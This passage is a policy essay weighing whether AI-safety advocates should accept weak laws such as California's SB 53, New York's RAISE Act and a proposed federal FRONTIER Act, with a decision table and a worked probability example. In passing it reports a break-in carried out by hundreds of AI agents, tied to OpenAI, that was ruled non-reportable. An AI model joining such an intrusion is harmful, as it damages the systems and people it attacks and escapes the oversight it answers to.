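This is a more serious kind of legal lock-in than an outdated definition, because the law would give power to those who benefit from keeping it in place. Licensing is the most likely cause, since companies with licences would gain from keeping competitors out. The early AI rules that governments weakened or abolished provide little evidence against Ball's argument, because most of them had not been in force long enough to make anyone powerful. But his argument is only a weak objection to a transparency law. Ball himself said, "You can do small things now," and he called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices", as Zeff reports. He and Wiener supported the same law, although Wiener had wanted a stronger one and Ball did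 not think anyone knew enough to write it.

Waiting for AI to stabilize before regulating it is useful only if it will stabilize, and developers have changed their methods faster than legislators have finished bills. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the best safety practices already exist but nobody enforces them, mainly because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The claim about policymakers is the essay's own estimate and is hard to check. The overall argument is most convincing for simple duties such as reporting incidents, and least convincing for licensing, which requires someone to decide how safe a system must be.

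In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (Salib, 2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib defended New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had just passed. He addressed people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but oppose each bill that tries to prevent one. Critics complained that some of the act's terms were vague and that the attorney general had too few staff to enforce it. Salib replied that such complaints would apply to almost any law. He argued that rejecting a bill for a better one makes sense only if you can describe the better one and have some reason to expect a legislature to offer it. He saw no sign that Congress would soon pass an AI safety law, and by December 2026 it still had not.

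SB 1047 doesn't fit well with Salib's view that defeating good bills would probably lead to worse laws or none. Ball opposed the bill, Newsom vetoed it, and a year later California passed a law that Ball liked better, though the result was less good for people who wanted audits and a duty of reasonable care. The New York bill was also less certain to become law as written than Salib's title suggests. The governor had not yet signed it, and before she did, she obtained amendments that removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

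### How a small law might lead to a larger one

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the standard account of policy windows. Problems, proposals and political moods usually develop separately. A window opens when an event or an election brings them together, and it may soon close. This is a reason to have a bill written beforehand, because people who start drafting after the event are often too late. Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* describes what a law can do after it passes, which political scientists call policy feedback. A law can give some groups money or rights that they will defend, give officials experience, and change what people expect from government. These effects are a reason to have a law in force, even a small one.

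SB 53 has served as a model for other legislation. New York copied its revenue test, and CSIS finds that the core elements of state AI bills, including SB 53, are inspiring a possible federal bill. But a bill doesn't have to become law to serve as a model. SB 1047 never took effect, yet legislators reused its threshold, safety plans and whistleblower protections in SB 53. In November 2026 the governor's panel returned to several ideas that SB 53 had left out.

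Supporters also expected SB 53 to produce information. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said it would "help give us all the evidence we need" for policy (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*). Jessica Newman, a researcher at Berkeley, expected it to reveal signs of threats in time. The first serious test went badly, because the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 has made companies' safety plans public, which lets outsiders accuse a company of breaking its own plan, but it has produced much less evidence about what the models do. A transparency law can be a useful first step only if companies have to report the events that legislators need to know about.

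There is little evidence on whether a weak law builds government expertise. A law does so if it requires an office to hire people and use what they know. Wiener recalled that agencies often don't want to run a new law, and that it took some negotiation to settle on the Office of Emergency Services for SB 53. That office receives reports but doesn't judge whether a developer's plan is adequate, so it has had few chances to learn how. New York's law creates a new office to oversee developers, which may build more expertise.

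A law's defenders take longer to appear. Colorado replaced its AI Act before anyone had gained from it. The companies that already comply with SB 53 have some reason to defend it, since it binds their competitors too. Illinois may create stronger defenders from 2028, when developers there will have to pay outside auditors every year. Auditors will want the law to survive, but they may care more about keeping their clients than about strict audits.

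A first law can reassure cautious legislators in other states that they won't be acting alone. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the sponsors of New York's bill said the California law made clear that safeguards were "both necessary and possible" (New York State Senate, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*).

Some opponents of regulation also see a weak law as a foothold for stronger ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported SB 1047, and the only serious argument he found against it was that it was a "stalking horse" (Aaronson, *In Support of SB 1047*). On this view, the bill's contents hardly matter, because once a law treats catastrophic risk as serious, people who worry about that risk will keep demanding more. Aaronson replied that people could make this argument against any AI law. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that technology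 companies also quietly resisted SB 53, although it was much weaker than SB 1047. They may have disliked the duties it imposed or feared that stricter laws would follow.

### How a small law might get in the way

A weak law can give people false assurance. Newsom had made this complaint about SB 1047, but he was candid about the limits of SB 53, which he said "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. California's legislators also kept working on the issue, passing two more laws on AI safety assessment within a year. False assurance may be a greater danger outside the legislature. When an official says that a break-in by hundreds of AI agents did not have to be reported, a busy listener could easily conclude that it wasn't serious.

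The law also relies on companies' fear of embarrassment. Wiener said that a company without a safety policy could admit it, but that he expected few to do so because of the blowback. His expectation is reasonable while journalists and customers are paying attention, but fear of embarrassment does little to stop a company from publishing a long, carefully written plan with little substance.

Leicht was more worried in 2024 about wasted political capital. He argued that the campaign for SB 1047 had brought its opponents together, so next time they would already know one another and which arguments worked. He also thought advocates had damaged their credibility by emphasizing the danger of AI-made diseases. Some officials came to think this danger was closer than it was, and trusted the advocates less when studies suggested that current models added little to the risk.

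Leicht's prediction about opponents was partly right. The industry-backed fund Leading the Future began to oppose strict state laws in 2025, but SB 53 met milder resistance. Wiener told Zeff that some large laboratories didn't support SB 53 but were "not at war with it", and Meta called it a step in the right direction. The loss of credibility over biology may also have been temporary, because in 2025 several developers added safeguards after they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Leicht's warning applies mainly to ambitious early bills. A small bill uses up less goodwill, so his argument about political capital favours starting with one.

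SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident has already caused trouble. Americans for Responsible Innovation also pointed out that the law gives nobody the power to act in an emergency, even if a company reports that a catastrophe is about to happen. That gap would matter more in a federal law, which would be harder to amend.

The most serious risk is that politicians trade a weak law for preemption. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in October 2025 that he feared a "watered-down ineffective law" from Congress that also blocked the states. A state law can make such a trade easier, because Congress can copy it and claim to have dealt with the problem. But it can also lead Congress to offer more in exchange for preemption. In 2025 supporters of the ten-year moratorium offered no federal safety rules in return. By June 2026 states had passed frontier safety laws, and the sponsors of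 the federal draft offered safety frameworks and audits twice a year. They published the draft before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain the better offer. The state laws probably contributed, although worry about Anthropic's Mythos model was also growing that spring.

### Small remedies for an enormous problem

Leicht thinks small demands are bad politics when the people making them describe an enormous danger. If advocates call AI the riskiest technology in history and then ask for a reporting form, politicians will doubt either the danger or the advocates. A politician who wants to become known for an issue also needs a solution to campaign on, and Leicht thinks "We should at least…" is a weak slogan.

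Leicht qualified his argument after readers objected. He still held that many lukewarm supporters prefer the smallest bill, but acknowledged that the few politicians who will draft bills and campaign for them need something larger. He did not recommend demanding a comprehensive law at once, because he thought nobody yet knew what it should contain.

The obvious argument for taking a weak law is that modest bills are easier to pass. SB 53 and the weakened RAISE Act became law, while SB 1047 did not, though Utah's modest bill also failed. SB 1047 failed despite its popularity. Wiener said polls had shown almost 80% support for it in California, although Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that people knew enough about the subject for such polls to mean much. But the bill also needed Governor Newsom's consent, and a smaller bill was easier for him to sign.

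But Leicht's claim about champions fits the record quite well. Wiener and Alex Bores, the most prominent sponsors of state frontier laws, both began with stronger bills and accepted weaker ones. Neither took up the issue to pass a disclosure rule. A movement that had asked only for disclosure from the start might have struggled to attract them.

Advocates can avoid some of the mismatch by supporting a small bill and saying publicly how little it does. Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. This approach also partly satisfies Soares, whose main demand was that people say plainly what they believe. It may annoy companies and legislators, but they will find it harder to claim later that everyone was satisfied.

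### What the failed bill did for the one that passed

SB 1047 shaped SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the focus on transparency in that year's state bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047. According to Transformer, the expert report that followed the veto mostly recommended the policies Newsom had just rejected, but didn't seriously discuss liability. Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the report, had opposed SB 1047, so her support probably made those policies more respectable than Wiener could have made them alone.

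The fight also got people to pay attention. Senator Scott Wiener says he published an outline in 2023 and texted it to investors and technology executives, but hardly anyone replied. He introduced the full bill in February 2024, and it drew very little debate for about three months, until some popular accounts on X attacked it. After the veto, his office claimed in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the debate had forced the major laboratories to say which protections they could accept. That gave Wiener a better idea of what could pass the following year.

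The stronger bill may also have helped by making SB 53 look moderate. This is hard to test, because SB 53 was in fact moderate, and companies might have tolerated it without the comparison.

This doesn't prove that California needed a failed bill first. The largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans, and another legislator might have proposed writing those promises into law. If Soares's friend was right, a weaker bill could have passed in 2024, and California lost a year by trying for more. The fight also hurt Wiener, who called it "exceptionally painful" and said it had lost him supporters.

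### Where the audits came from

The push for outside audits predates SB 53, as the 2024 bill SB 1047 also included a requirement for them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with audits by November 2025, less than two months after Newsom signed SB 53. Illinois then passed a law that kept California's general approach and added an annual audit. SB 53 therefore probably influenced the form of the Illinois law more than its strictest requirement, the audit.

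New York's law is even less clearly a result of SB 53. Bores told Tech Brew (2025) that he wrote his first draft in August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and sent it to all the major developers for comment. He wrote another version that December, a month before Wiener introduced SB 53. SB 53 did influence the final text, because Governor Hochul and the legislature moved the New York bill much closer to it.

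This could be evidence against accepting a weak law as a foothold, since SB 53 gave New York's governor a weaker text to copy when she amended her state's bill. But if she would otherwise have vetoed the bill, SB 53 may be the reason it became law.

### What nobody can find out

Researchers could investigate some of the alternative history. Newsom's advisers could say whether he would have signed a transparency law in 2024, and drafts or messages from the time could confirm their account. Records of the New York negotiations might show whether Hochul had threatened a veto. Comparing successive drafts in Illinois could show when the audit clause was added and where it came from.

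Even with complete records, no one could know what would have happened after different choices. If SB 1047 had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI might have tested its agents more carefully, and the attack that changed the debate might never have happened. If California had passed no law, the attack might have frightened legislators into passing a stronger one, or Congress might have preempted the states before the attack. Comparing states with and without frontier laws won't settle this either, because there are very few such laws, legislators copy one another, and the states that acted first were probably already more willing to regulate.

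SB 53 is therefore not proof that accepting a weak law works or that holding out would have worked better. The terms of a particular bill are much easier to examine than the effects of either strategy.

### Terms for accepting or refusing

| Question about the bill | A reason to accept | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| What will people outside the company learn? | Test results and near misses, while there is time to act | Only what the company chooses to tell them, or news of harm already done |
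| Who can strengthen it? | An agency, or a legislature that amends its laws often | Only a deadlocked legislature, or an official who may only loosen it |
| Does it bar stricter laws? | No, or only until a fixed date soon | Yes, with no end date |
| What happens to existing law? | Courts and attorneys general keep their powers | Companies or their assessors gain immunity |
| Is there a better bill? | Nobody has one with a realistic chance | One has sponsors and likely votes, and needs the advocates' support |

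In a weak law, a ban on stricter laws is worse than most omissions, because legislators can add a missing duty later if the law leaves them free to do so.

A weak law can be worth accepting even if it makes a strong law less likely. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the weak law would prevent 10% of the expected harm, a strong law would prevent 60%, and advocates who refuse the weak law have a 30% chance of getting the strong one. Refusing then prevents 18% of the harm on average. Accepting prevents 10% for certain and another 50% if the strong law follows. Accepting is therefore better unless it reduces the chance of the strong law from 30% to below 16%.

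A pure disclosure law that prevents no harm by itself has to meet a higher standard, and accepting it makes sense only if doing so raises the chance of the strong law above 30%. A ban on stricter laws could push the chance below both figures. The example leaves out harm that happens before a strong law passes. Counting that harm would favour accepting a weak law that prevents some of it.

SB 53 was worth taking on these terms, even though it did badly on the first question in the table. It barred cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but California's legislature can still amend it or pass stricter laws in any session. It also left companies' other legal obligations in place. No stronger California bill had a realistic chance that year.

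The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, is a harder case because it was stronger than SB 53 in most respects. But its ban on stricter state rules had no end date, its thresholds could only rise, and it protected licensed assessors from most lawsuits. Advocates would have been right to refuse it unless Congress let states set stricter rules or gave the ban an expiry date. Neither change would add to any company's federal duties. Refusing the original became easier to defend that November, when Lori Trahan outlined a version that allowed stricter state rules, although her version was far from certain to pass.

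The value of a foothold also depends on how much time is left. Advocates who expect ten years of gradual progress can accept a law that does little now and improve it several times, but those who expect a catastrophe within two years should value a law almost entirely for what it does before then. A disclosure law may do close to nothing in that time. Waiting for a better law is no more attractive on that timescale, so Soares would rather spend the time persuading politicians that the danger is real.
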